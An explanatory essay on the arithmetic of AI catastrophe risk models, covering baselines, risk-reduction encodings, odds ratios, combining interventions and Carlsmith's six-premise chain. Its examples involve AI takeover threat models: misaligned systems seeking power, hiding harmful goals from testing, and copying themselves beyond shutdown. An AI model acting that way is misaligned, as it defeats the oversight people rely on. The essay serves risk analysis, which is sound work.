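# How quantitative models of AI catastrophe represent the effect of a policy or research programme

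## Catastrophe models and the number that stands for an intervention

A quantitative model of AI catastrophe calculates the probability that artificial intelligence causes some enormous harm, such as human extinction or the deaths of billions of people. Economists, philosophers and risk analysts usually build these models to help with a choice, such as whether a government's package of safety measures is worth its cost, how much of national income to spend on safety, or which of two research groups a donor should fund. The probability of catastrophe is not enough to make any of these choices, so the modeller also needs a number for how much the policy, the research or the money would change it.

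In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a review that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace quantitative risk modelling to the nuclear and aerospace industries, and above all to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined the results. This works when engineers can list the possible failures in advance, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for general-purpose AI systems that operate in open-ended settings. They also observe that most work on AI catastrophe has stayed qualitative, which makes it hard to use for ranking safety measures or comparing policies, so models that put a number on an intervention are a minority. Regulators are asking for more of them. The European Union's Code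 of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risk with "state of the art" methods, without defining what those are.

### Probabilities and chains of steps

The probability of an AI catastrophe of this size is a degree of belief given the evidence, because none has ever happened and there is no frequency to count. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a cost-benefit argument for more public spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, Shulman and Thornley suggest imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours. These worlds differ in everything we are unsure about, and each possibility appears in proportion to its likelihood on our best evidence. A 1% risk of catastrophe means that catastrophe strikes in one out of every hundred of these worlds.

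A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from human-level AI over the next century at 10%. Shulman and Thornley show that he multiplied the chance that somebody builds such AI by 2120, which he put at 50%, by the conditional probability of existential catastrophe if they do, which he put at 20%.

A model of this kind can have any number of steps. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance that developers build an AI system able to overpower them by 2050, a 40% chance that the system has harmful goals if they build it, and a 25% chance that it escapes control and causes a catastrophe if both are true. Multiplying the three gives 5%. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has this structure, with six steps.

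Contrary to a common objection, multiplying the steps does not treat them as independent, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies the method to attacks that proceed in stages, explains that when each stage's probability assumes all earlier stages succeeded, the product is exact by the chain rule of probability. The result is wrong if an analyst estimates a later step without assuming the earlier ones. If the analyst above asks only how likely it is that a hostile AI escapes control by 2050, the correct answer is 5%, because that event already includes the first two steps. Multiplying by 50% and 40% again gives 1%, which understates the risk fivefold.

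A chain also covers only the route it describes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits existential risk into the part that comes through a sudden AI-driven catastrophe and the part that does not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. An analyst who leaves out the gradual part assumes its probability is zero. An intervention that blocks one route may do nothing about the other.

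### Simulations and influence diagrams

Modellers are rarely sure of their inputs, and many handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller gives each input a range instead of a single value, and a computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Two ranges from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) give a small example. The risk without any safety effort is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2%, and the share of it that unlimited effort could remove is equally likely to lie anywhere between none and all. Multiplying the two gives an average removable risk of 0.5 percentage points, the same as multiplying the midpoints. But the simulation also shows the spread, with half of the draws below about 0.37 points and one in five below 0.1.

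That example draws the two inputs independently. The research organisation Rethink Priorities does the same in its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (2023), a tool that draws 150,000 samples to compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Its staff note that if projects that might backfire were correlated with futures in which humanity spreads quickly through space, the expected value of work against existential risk might be hugely negative. They have no particular reason to think this correlation exists, but they worry that hardly anyone has looked for it.

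An influence diagram is a network of uncertain events, decisions and outcomes, with arrows showing what depends on what. Somebody chooses the value of each decision node, while chance determines the others. Suppose a government must decide whether to set up a review board for risky AI projects. An arrow runs from that decision to the event "a developer releases an unsafe system", which has a probability of 10% without the board and 7% with it. Another arrow runs from the release to catastrophe, which follows 20% of unsafe releases. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 2% without the board and 1.4% with it, so the effect of setting up the board is a reduction of 0.6 percentage points.

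*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) represents review boards in much this way. Its diagram has a separate arrow from the board to each type of project that might produce a self-improving AI, because a board might have considerable control over large dedicated projects but little over an AI that emerges from existing networks such as the Internet.

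### Baseline risk

Every estimate of an intervention's effect is relative to the *baseline risk*, the probability of catastrophe over a stated period without the intervention. The period is easy to leave out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to a question from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a poll of AI researchers. The question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but it doesn't specify a period. One respondent may have been thinking of the next twenty years and another of the next thousand, and their answers don't show which.

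The percentage by which an intervention cuts risk depends on the period over which the risk is measured. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with his figure for nuclear war and get a risk of at least 17% over the next hundred years. If the risk is the same in every decade, 17% over the century is about 1.85% per decade. Their best guess is that the measures they recommend would cut this decade's risk by 0.5 percentage points, or 27% of the decade's total. If the effect ends with the decade, though, the century's risk falls only from 17% to about 16.6%, a cut of 2.5%. A rival project that removes 5% of the century's risk would therefore reduce it by twice as much, even though a 27% cut looks five times larger than a 5% cut.

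If the same measures instead took 0.5 percentage points off the risk in every decade, the century's risk would fall to about 12.7%, a cut ten times as large as in the one-decade case. So a modeller has to specify how long the effect lasts as well as how long the risk does. Rethink Priorities assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades and never permanently. Jones avoids the problem by treating the danger as a single event at the end of a period of, say, ten years, so that the risk for the period is the whole risk. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their constant rate is also a simplification, since the most dangerous years for AI may be more than a decade away, although the world may also be better prepared by then.

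A baseline also needs an assumption about what everyone else will do. Jones defines his as the risk with no safety effort, whereas people answering the survey question have presumably allowed for what governments and AI companies are likely to do. Suppose the risk is 10% if nobody acts and 6% if others carry on as planned. A programme that removes a fifth of the risk lowers it by 2 percentage points from the first baseline and 1.2 from the second, and it may achieve nothing if it duplicates what others were going to do anyway. A warning such as "This will happen unless somebody acts" describes the world without countermeasures, so a modeller who reads it as a forecast gets a baseline that is too high.

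### Four ways to write down an effect

An *encoding* is the mathematical form in which a modeller enters an intervention's effect. Published models use four main ones.

*Relative risk reduction* is the share of the baseline risk that the intervention removes. A relative reduction of 20% turns a risk of 10% into 8%, and a risk of 1% into 0.8%. Jones uses this form, and the share removed grows with spending up to the maximum that effort can remove.

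A *percentage-point cut* is the baseline risk minus the risk with the intervention, which medical researchers call the absolute risk reduction. The modeller states it directly, so it stays the same when someone revises the baseline. Shulman and Thornley use this measure when they estimate that their whole package would reduce risk across all three dangers by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade.

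*Success times counterfactual impact* is the chance that a project works, multiplied by the risk it would remove that nobody else would have removed. A project with a 10% chance of removing one point of risk, half of which others would have removed anyway, has an expected effect of 0.05 points. Rethink Priorities' model is close to this form, because a random draw in each sample determines whether a project succeeds, does nothing or makes matters worse. The model also nests one form inside another, since it expresses the size of a success as a relative reduction in yearly risk.

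A *conditional-probability shift* is a change in the probability of one step of a scenario, given the steps before it. In the chain that came to 5%, lowering the last step from 25% to 20% lowers the total to 4%. Barrett and Baum's diagrams have this form, since each decision affects the catastrophe only through particular events, but the diagrams include no numbers.

One intervention can be expressed in any of these forms, and anyone who knows the baseline (and, for a shift in one step, the other steps) can convert between them. Shulman and Thornley do this in a footnote, where a cut of 0.2 percentage points from a yearly pandemic risk of 1% becomes a 20% reduction. Analysts who disagree about the baseline will get different results. If two analysts agree that a policy removes a fifth of the risk, but one thinks the risk is 10% and the other 1%, the first will calculate a cut of 2 percentage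 points and the second a cut of 0.2.

### A number nobody has measured

Most of these figures are judgments. Shulman and Thornley write that a full defence of their 0.1 points would take more room than their chapter allows. They suggest instead that, in the imagined set of worlds, the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. That may well be right, but their conclusion depends on it. They put the cost of the package at no more than $400 billion and the value of a 0.1-point cut, on cautious assumptions, at $646 billion. The package therefore breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, and below that its costs exceed its benefits. At 0.5 points, the figure they think more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the costs.

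Jones is equally open that he is making assumptions. His key quantity is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate, and his simulations vary it from 0 to 0.99, nearly its full possible range. With the fraction at one half, a baseline risk of 1% and his other standard values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade. With the fraction at one fifth, it is to spend 7.2%. If spending is five times less effective than in the standard case, he calculates, the best amount is zero. Across 10 million simulated combinations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of them it is zero.

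When Rethink Priorities' model counts a long future, 150,000 samples are too few to settle the expected value of a project against existential risk, and the estimate swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. It stabilises only after billions of samples, and even then it depends on the chances of success and backfiring that the user entered. In 2026 Rethink Priorities announced a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donors' contributions among other funds according to a newer model's estimates of how cost-effective the work they support is.

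## The arithmetic of the four encodings

Let r₀ be the baseline risk and r₁ the risk with the intervention. Each encoding is a rule that calculates r₁ from r₀, and the rules differ in which other inputs the modeller has to supply.

- Relative risk reduction: r₁ = r₀ × (1 − f), where f is the share removed.
- Percentage-point cut: r₁ = r₀ − d, where d is the number of points removed.
- Success times counterfactual impact: r₁ = r₀ − p × c, where p is the chance of success and c is the counterfactual impact in points.
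- Conditional-probability shift: r₁ = a × s′. Here s is the probability of the step that the intervention changes, s′ is its new value, and a is the product of all the other steps, so that r₀ = a × s.

Statisticians also use the *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% risk has odds of 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. The odds ratio is the odds with the intervention divided by the odds without it. To apply an odds ratio θ, the modeller multiplies the baseline odds by θ and converts the result back into a probability, r₁ = θr₀ / (1 − r₀ + θr₀).

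If the baseline risk is 10% and a policy removes 30% of it, the risk falls to 7%, a cut of 3 percentage points. The odds fall from 0.111 to 0.075, so the odds ratio is about 0.68. A project has the same expected effect if it has a 50% chance of removing 6 points that nobody else would have removed. If the baseline is the product of a chain of probabilities, in which one step is 0.50 and the rest multiply to 0.20, the policy is equivalent to lowering that step from 0.50 to 0.35.

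A relative reduction of f cuts the risk by f × r₀ points and has an odds ratio of (1 − f)(1 − r₀) / (1 − (1 − f)r₀). Conversely, an odds ratio of θ is a relative reduction of f = 1 − θ / (1 − r₀ + θr₀). All of these conversions depend on the baseline r₀. The handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical trials, likewise notes that a relative effect can't be re-expressed as an absolute one without assuming a baseline. For example, *A systematic review and meta-analysis on heat thresholds for maternal health* assumed a baseline of 7.5% to convert risk ratios from many studies into odds ratios.

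People often misread an odds ratio as a ratio of risks. The error is small at a 10% baseline, where a policy that cuts the risk by 30% has an odds ratio of 0.68, which looks like a 32% cut. But a policy that takes the risk from 60% to 42% also cuts it by 30%, and its odds ratio is 0.48. Reading that as a 52% cut exaggerates the policy's effect by almost three quarters.

### Moving the baseline

At a 10% baseline, all of these forms describe the same policy, so the choice between them matters only when someone applies the number to a different baseline. The table shows the remaining risk for three analysts who accept the same figure for the policy's effect but start from different baselines.

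| What the analysts agree on | Baseline 1% | Baseline 10% | Baseline 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% relative reduction | 0.7% | 7% | 42% |
| Cut of 3 percentage points | −2% | 7% | 57% |
| Odds ratio of 0.68 | 0.68% | 7% | 50% |

When the risk is 60%, the policy removes 18 percentage points under the relative form and 3 under the points form. Multiplying these cuts by the value of the lives at stake makes the policy six times as valuable under the relative form.

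At a baseline of 1%, the points form produces a negative probability. In a medical example from Cochrane, a treatment that removed 10 points in a trial leaves patients whose risk is 7% with a risk of −3%. Success times counterfactual impact fails in the same way at higher baselines, because the modeller has to subtract all 6 points whenever the project succeeds. This problem may go unnoticed in a Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 2% or 18% and the policy removes 3 points. The first case gives −1%, which the modeller sets to zero, so the average cut is 2.5 points instead of 3.

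A conditional-probability shift behaves like a relative reduction as long as analysts disagree only about the other steps. If the other steps multiply to 0.02 instead of 0.20, lowering the changed step from 0.50 to 0.35 lowers the risk from 1% to 0.7%. But a chain that contains a step of 0.50 cannot exceed 50%, so an analyst who believes the risk is 60% must assign that step a higher probability, say 0.75, with the others multiplying to 0.80. The policy's effect then depends on how the change to the step is defined. Setting the step to 0.35 whatever its starting point lowers the risk to 28%, subtracting 0.15 from it lowers the risk to 48%, and reducing it by 30% lowers the risk to 42%. A modeller who writes only "0.50 to 0.35" hasn't specified which of these changes is meant.

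The relative form is also ambiguous, because the ratio can be taken for catastrophe or for survival. A policy that cuts a 10% chance of catastrophe by 30% also raises the chance of survival from 90% to 93%, which multiplies it by 1.033. At the 60% baseline, that multiplier raises survival from 40% to 41.3%, which leaves a risk of 58.7%, whereas cutting the risk by 30% would leave 42%. At the 1% baseline, it gives an impossible survival probability of 102%. Percentage points and odds ratios don't have this problem, because they describe the same change whichever outcome the modeller counts. Cochrane's rule of thumb is to take the ratio for the less common outcome. For most people who model AI catastrophe that is the catastrophe, but for someone who puts the risk at 90% it is survival, so the two modellers would express the same policy in different terms.

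These choices can also change which of two policies looks better. Norton, Miller and colleagues studied comparisons between treatments that no trial had tested against each other, and proved that risk ratios, risk differences and odds ratios may rank them very differently. The same can happen with AI policies, because different people estimate their effects from different baselines. Suppose one analyst thinks a licensing law would cut the risk from 10% to 7%, and another thinks a research programme would cut it from 40% to 30%. The law has the larger relative reduction, 30% against 25%. The programme has the larger percentage-point cut, 10 against 3, and the stronger odds ratio, 0.64 against 0.68. If a funder applies the programme's figures to a 10% baseline, the remaining risk is 7.5% using the relative reduction, 6.7% using the odds ratio and zero using the percentage-point cut, compared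 with 7% under the law.

It helps to report an effect in more than one form, because the reader can then work out the baseline. An absolute reduction of 3 percentage points and a relative reduction of 30%, for example, imply a baseline of 10%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial on these measures, notes that the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials recommend giving relative and absolute measures together. Which form stays constant from one baseline to another is an empirical question, and the evidence on it comes from trials and accident records.

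Percentage points can mislead in another way when the period is very long. Eevee and Thorstad (2023), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticise a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He assumed that humanity could survive on Earth for a billion years at a population of one billion, and concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He has to mean percentage points, because a cut expressed as a share of the existing risk would have to be multiplied by the baseline, making the benefit ten times smaller at a 10% baseline. He also has to mean the risk over the whole billion years. If the risk per century is rᵤ and there are N centuries, the total is 1 − (1 − rᵤ)ᴺ, which over ten million centuries is practically 100% for any ordinary value of rᵤ. Lowering the total by a millionth of a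 percentage point therefore means giving humanity at least one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, which requires a risk below two in a million in every century. For anyone who thinks the present risk is 10% per century, that is a cut by a factor of more than 50,000, although it looks tiny in percentage points.

This depends on the risk being the same in every century. Dan Keys, replying to the post, instead supposed a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and then a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest. Raising the total chance of survival by one in a hundred million then only requires raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01%, and his arithmetic is right. Thorstad answered that a declining risk needs an argument and not just a model. That is fair, but a constant risk over ten million centuries needs an argument too. Thorstad's figures for a constant risk are wrong.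 He says the risk must fall more than 100,000-fold, to about 1.6 in a million per century, but the correct values are about 54,000-fold and 1.8 in a million. The cut is still enormous, so his point holds.

### Two interventions at once

If a second policy would on its own cut the 10% risk by 40%, to 6%, the risk remaining with both policies in place depends on how their effects combine. It is 4.2% if the relative reductions multiply (10% × 0.7 × 0.6), 3% if the percentage-point reductions add, and about 4.1% if the odds ratios multiply (0.68 × 0.57 ≈ 0.39). If the larger reduction already includes all of the smaller one, the remaining risk is 6%.

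Counting worlds makes it easier to see why these answers differ. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 end in catastrophe. The first policy alone would save 30 of them and the second alone would save 40, so their combined effect depends on how many worlds both would save. Adding the percentage-point reductions assumes no overlap, so the two policies save 70 worlds and 30 still end in catastrophe. Multiplying the relative reductions assumes that the second policy saves 40% of the worlds the first would have saved and 40% of the rest. The overlap is then 12, and 42 worlds still end in catastrophe. In the nested case, the overlap is all 30, and 60 worlds still end in catastrophe. Two agencies that inspect the same laboratories for the same faults might come close to the nested case.

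If each policy saves the worlds it would have saved alone, and the pair saves no others, the answer lies between 3% and 6%. The combined effect can also fall outside this range. A monitoring system that detects an AI copying itself to outside computers saves very few worlds if nobody has the authority to shut the AI down, and that authority is of little use if nobody detects the copying. Together they might save far more worlds than the sum of what each saves alone.

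A ceiling on risk reduction changes the answer again. Suppose the *mitigable share*, the part of the baseline risk that unlimited effort could remove, is one half, which is Jones's standard value. Then nothing can bring a 10% risk below 5%, so 4.2%, 4.1% and 3% are impossible. The first policy removes 3 of the 5 removable points, or 60%, and the second removes 4, or 80%. If the shares they leave multiply, 40% × 20% of the 5 points remains, which is 0.4 points, and the total risk is 5.4%. Two analysts who both multiply the reductions could therefore get 4.2% and 5.4%, because one multiplies shares of the whole risk and the other multiplies shares of the removable part.

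Overlap also complicates counterfactual impact. Under the multiplying rule, the two policies together remove 5.8 points. Alone, they would remove 3 and 4, a total of 7. Counting only what each adds to the other gives 1.8 and 2.8, a total of 4.6. All these figures are correct, but the counterfactual impacts of every project in a field will not add up to the effect of the field.

When projects may fail, their combined effect also depends on whether they tend to succeed together. Suppose the two policies are instead projects, each with a 50% chance of success, and that success removes 60% of the risk in one case and 80% in the other. The expected reductions are still 30% and 40%. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the expected risk is 4.2%, the same as before. If both rest on the same idea and so succeed or fail together, it is 5.4%. If they rest on rival ideas, exactly one of which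 is right, it is 3%. A funder with these options would do better to back the rivals, but could not tell this from the projects' separate estimates. Adding percentage points fails when both projects succeed, because they would remove 6 and 8 points from a baseline of only 10.

The rule is different when two policies act on separate dangers. Humanity must survive each of them, so if the dangers are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) uses this model, with money spent on each danger adding percentage points to the chance of surviving it. In an example from the paper, the survival chances are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2% (4% × 80%), so the 5-point gain is worth more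 than the 40-point gain. More generally, money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio of survival chance to percentage points gained per dollar.

In one experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million between three independent dangers. On average they spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers drew the survival chances at random from between 1% and 99%, so many of the dangers were much worse than most estimates of any real one, and it is unclear how much the error matters at lower risks. When Elga posted the paper on a forum, a commenter pointed out that adding the points is close to correct if every risk is 10% or less, and Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first does 10% more good than the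 same improvement to the second. If they are 80% and 99%, it does about 24% more.

### Diminishing returns

Each way of combining interventions also assumes something about diminishing returns, whether or not the modeller intended it. Suppose a government adopts four policies, one after another, each of which would cut the 10% risk by 3 percentage points on its own.

| Rule for combining | After one | After two | After three | After four |
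|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reductions multiply | 7.0% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Points add | 7.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | −2.0% |
| Odds ratios multiply | 7.0% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Cuts coincide | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

If the cuts add, returns don't diminish until the risk reaches zero. If they coincide, policies after the first remove nothing. The multiplying rule lies in between, with the four policies removing 3, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.0 points. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment that uses this rule. Participants face a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing all the bonus they have earned and any chance to earn more, and each small, fixed payment halves the risk. Starting from 10%, the first payment removes 5 points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Economic models of safety spending often use a smooth version of the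 same rule, an exponential curve.

At low risks the odds-ratio rule gives almost the same result as multiplying the risk itself, but at high risks the two differ. If the risk starts at 90% and each policy multiplies the odds by 0.68, the first policy removes 4 points, the second 5 and the third 7. The sixth makes the largest cut, nearly 10 points, taking the risk from 57% to 47%, and each later policy removes less. If each policy instead cut the risk by a relative 30%, the first would remove 27 points and each later one less.

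The odds form usually better fits the views of someone who thinks the risk is 90%. Such a person tends to think that several separate things would have to go right, and that fixing one accomplishes little until the others are fixed too. But someone might instead put the risk at 90% because nobody has yet tried an obvious remedy, and then the first attempt could help a great deal.

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a blog post, seeks a scale for extinction risk on which society should be prepared to spend the same amount on each one-unit reduction, whatever the starting level. If each policy costs the same, that scale is the logarithm of the risk under the multiplying rule, the logarithm of the odds under the odds-ratio rule, and the probability itself if percentage points add. The post expresses doubt about whether this is the right question, and there is reason for that doubt,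 because what society should be prepared to spend on a reduction depends on its benefit as well as its cost, and the benefit depends on how many percentage points it removes. Halving a 20% risk saves ten times as many people in expectation as halving a 2% risk, even if both cost the same.

### What "independent" can mean

People often justify multiplying numbers in a risk model by claiming independence. The word can refer to at least three different assumptions, and a model can satisfy one and violate another.

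*Independent failures* are events in the world that do not affect each other's probability. If two safety barriers each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. If they always fail together, for example because both rely on the same faulty monitoring software, both fail one time in ten. Safety engineers call a shared reason like this a common cause.

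The multiplying rule assumes *independent effects*, meaning that the second policy removes 40% of the risk whether or not the government has adopted the first. In the earlier chain, an AI system has a 0.50 chance of having harmful goals, and a system with such goals has a 0.20 chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe. Better testing lowers the first probability to 0.35 and better containment lowers the second to 0.12, which gives a risk of 4.2%. But testing may catch mainly the systems that hide their goals badly. Those that pass would then be unusually good at concealment, and more likely to escape as well. If containment lowers the second probability only to 0.16 once testing is in place, the risk is 5.6%. The chain rule still holds, but the modeller has used a conditional probability for harmful systems in general instead of for those that pass testing.

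A claim that two AI policies "work independently" is also incomplete without the scale. When relative reductions multiply, each policy removes the same share of the risk with or without the other, so they don't interact on that scale. They do interact on the points scale, because the second policy removes 4 points alone but 2.8 after the first. The same problem arises in epidemiology with risk factors for disease. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* simulates a case in which two risk factors have a joint effect exactly equal to the sum of their separate effects. Researchers who measure the interaction in that case with odds ratios instead of risk ratios will find one that isn't there. The error becomes noticeable at a baseline risk of about 10% and is very large at 30%.

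*Independent inputs* are an assumption about the modeller's uncertainty. A Monte Carlo simulation usually draws each uncertain quantity independently of the others, as if learning the value of one would tell the modeller nothing about the rest.

Even if the two barriers fail independently at any given level of AI capability, multiplying their overall failure probabilities can understate the chance that both fail, because both probabilities depend on the same unknown capability. Suppose each barrier fails 1% of the time if the AI is weak and 19% of the time if it is strong, and the two cases are equally likely. Each barrier then has a 10% chance of failing, and multiplying the two gives a 1% chance that both fail. The actual chance is 1.81%, the average of 0.01% in the weak case and 3.61% in the strong one.

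### When the larger risk is harder to reduce

The value of an intervention is affected most when the size of the risk is linked to how easily anyone can reduce it. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. If it is 2%, the problem is easy and a research programme would remove 60% of the risk. If it is 18%, the problem is hard and the programme would remove 10%.

The programme removes 1.2 points of risk in the easy case (60% of 2%) and 1.8 points in the hard case (10% of 18%), so the expected cut is 1.5 points. Multiplying the average risk (10%) by the average relative reduction (35%) gives 3.5 points, more than twice the correct figure.

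The general formula is

expected cut = average risk × average relative reduction + covariance of the two.

The covariance measures how two quantities move together. Here it is the average, across the two cases, of the risk's distance from its mean multiplied by the reduction's distance from its mean. In both cases the distances are 8 points and 25 points in opposite directions, so the covariance is −2 points, which accounts for the whole gap between 3.5 and 1.5. If the programme instead removed 10% of the small risk and 60% of the large one, the covariance would be +2 points and the expected cut 5.5 points. A table that lists only "risk: 2% or 18%" and "reduction: 10% or 60%" is therefore compatible with any expected cut from 1.5 to 5.5 points.

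The covariance could have either sign. If the risk is high because controlling an AI smarter than its makers is very difficult, then research will also achieve little, and the covariance is negative. If the risk is high mainly because companies have skipped cheap precautions, a law requiring them could remove a large part of it, and the covariance would be positive. Many people who work on AI safety seem to assume the first when they think about research and something like the second when they think about regulation. If they are right, a model that draws its inputs independently overstates the benefit of research and understates the benefit of regulation.

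Jones includes no correlation between the baseline risk, the mitigable share and the effectiveness of spending. His ranges give an average removable risk of 0.5 percentage points only if the baseline risk and the mitigable share are uncorrelated. If the mitigable share fell steadily from all to none as the baseline risk rose from 0 to 2%, the average would be 0.33 points. If the share rose steadily from none to all, the average would be 0.67. Neither extreme is plausible, and the spread is much smaller than the one Jones gets by varying his inputs one at a time. But a correlation changes the average itself, and running more simulations would not reveal this. Rethink Priorities' staff worried about a similar correlation, between projects that backfire and futures with very many people in them. It could have a much larger effect because the number of future people varies so widely.

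The modeller can ask for the reduction separately in each case, or ask for it in percentage points. In the example, the programme removes 1.2 or 1.8 points, and the average of those is the right answer without any correction. Asking for percentage points works only if the expert has thought through the cases. An expert who multiplies a general impression of "about 35%" by 10% has made the mistake before the modeller sees the number.

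Repeating the programme yields a smaller relative reduction in average risk each time. Suppose a funder could pay for several such programmes, each of which removes 60% of the remaining risk in the easy case and 10% in the hard case. The first lowers the average risk from 10% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 15%. The second lowers it to 7.45%, a reduction of about 12%, and the third to 6.6%, a reduction of 11%. The relative reduction within each case stays constant, but for someone who doesn't know which case is real, it falls towards 10% because the hard case makes up a growing share of the remaining risk. A modeller who correctly measured the first programme's effect at 15% and assumed the same effect for later ones would overestimate every programme after the first.

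## Scenario chains and influence diagrams

To use a conditional-probability shift, a modeller has to say which step of the scenario a policy changes, so how the scenario is divided matters before anyone estimates an effect. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, Carlsmith (2021) divided the scenario into six steps, which he called premises. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Here, a *misaligned* system is one that would seek power in ways its makers did not intend.

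Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last two columns, calculated from Carlsmith's figures, show the total risk if a policy made only that row's premise less likely.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Total if the premise is 10 points lower | Total if the odds of the premise halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
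| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

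Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. He sets aside what anyone could do about the risk, so a reader who wants to use his chain to value a policy has to add the policy to it.

### Moving a premise

If a research programme makes aligned systems easier to build and lowers the probability of the third premise from 0.40 to 0.30, the total falls from 5.1% to 3.9%, a cut of a quarter, or 1.3 percentage points. Because the steps multiply, cutting any other premise by a quarter would have the same effect. A ten-point cut has a larger effect on a less probable premise, which is why the 40% premises give the largest cuts in the table. This doesn't show that the third premise is the best place to spend money, since the chain leaves out costs and a ten-point cut may cost far more at one step than at another.

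Carlsmith's baseline includes what he expects other people to do. He allows for decades of further research in his 40% for the third premise. In his 65% for the fourth, he allows for "warning shots" (failures bad enough to alarm people but not catastrophic) and for companies' strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

The deadline can also cause a delay to be counted as prevention. A treaty that delayed APS systems from 2065 to 2075 would make the first premise false, so a modeller using this chain would count the whole risk as prevented even if the same catastrophe followed in 2080. Dropping the first premise gives the risk if such systems arrive by 2070, which is 7.9%. In that version, a delay lowers the estimate only if it makes one of the later premises less likely, for example by giving researchers time.

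Carlsmith thought the six premises miss some ways for AI systems to seize power, and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for them. If the research programme does nothing about these other routes, it removes 1.3 points from a total of 6 or 7, which is about a fifth of the risk rather than a quarter.

Splitting a scenario into more steps can also inflate a policy's estimated effect. An analyst with no detailed view of what a broad law would do might guess that it cuts the probability of each premise by a tenth. With six premises, the law then cuts the risk by 47%. In an appendix, Carlsmith gave a three-premise version of the argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. A tenth off each of those cuts the risk by only 27%. With the same guess and nearly the same baseline risk, the law looks much more effective in the longer chain. An analyst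 can guard against this by first estimating the law's effect on the total risk, then checking that the cuts to the separate steps combine to roughly that figure.

Carlsmith's low and high probabilities for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, so a one-quarter cut in the total is anywhere from 0.25 to 10 percentage points. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without updating the probabilities of the six premises, so a reader who adopts the new total has to guess which of them increased.

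### When the policy removes the easy cases

Lowering the probability of one premise and leaving the others unchanged assumes, often wrongly, that the cases the policy removes are as dangerous as the ones that remain.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds, developers deploy a misaligned system in 400. The misalignment is mild in 200 of these, and one in five of those worlds ends in catastrophe. It is severe in the other 200, and four in five of those end in catastrophe. That makes 40 + 160 = 200 catastrophes. A modeller with a two-step chain would write this as 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, where 0.5 is the probability of catastrophe given that a misaligned system is deployed.

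Now a research programme fixes every mild case. The first step falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and a modeller who keeps the second at 0.5 calculates that the risk has halved. But all the remaining misaligned systems are severe, so the second step has risen to 0.8. The total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, a cut of 20%. Had the programme fixed the severe cases and left the mild ones, it would have cut the risk by 80%. Halving the first step is compatible with either result, and the general rule is

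relative cut = share of cases fixed × (danger of the fixed cases ÷ average danger).

In the example, this is 0.5 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.2. If the same proportions held in Carlsmith's chain, a programme that halved the probability of the third premise would leave a risk of 4.1% rather than 2.6%.

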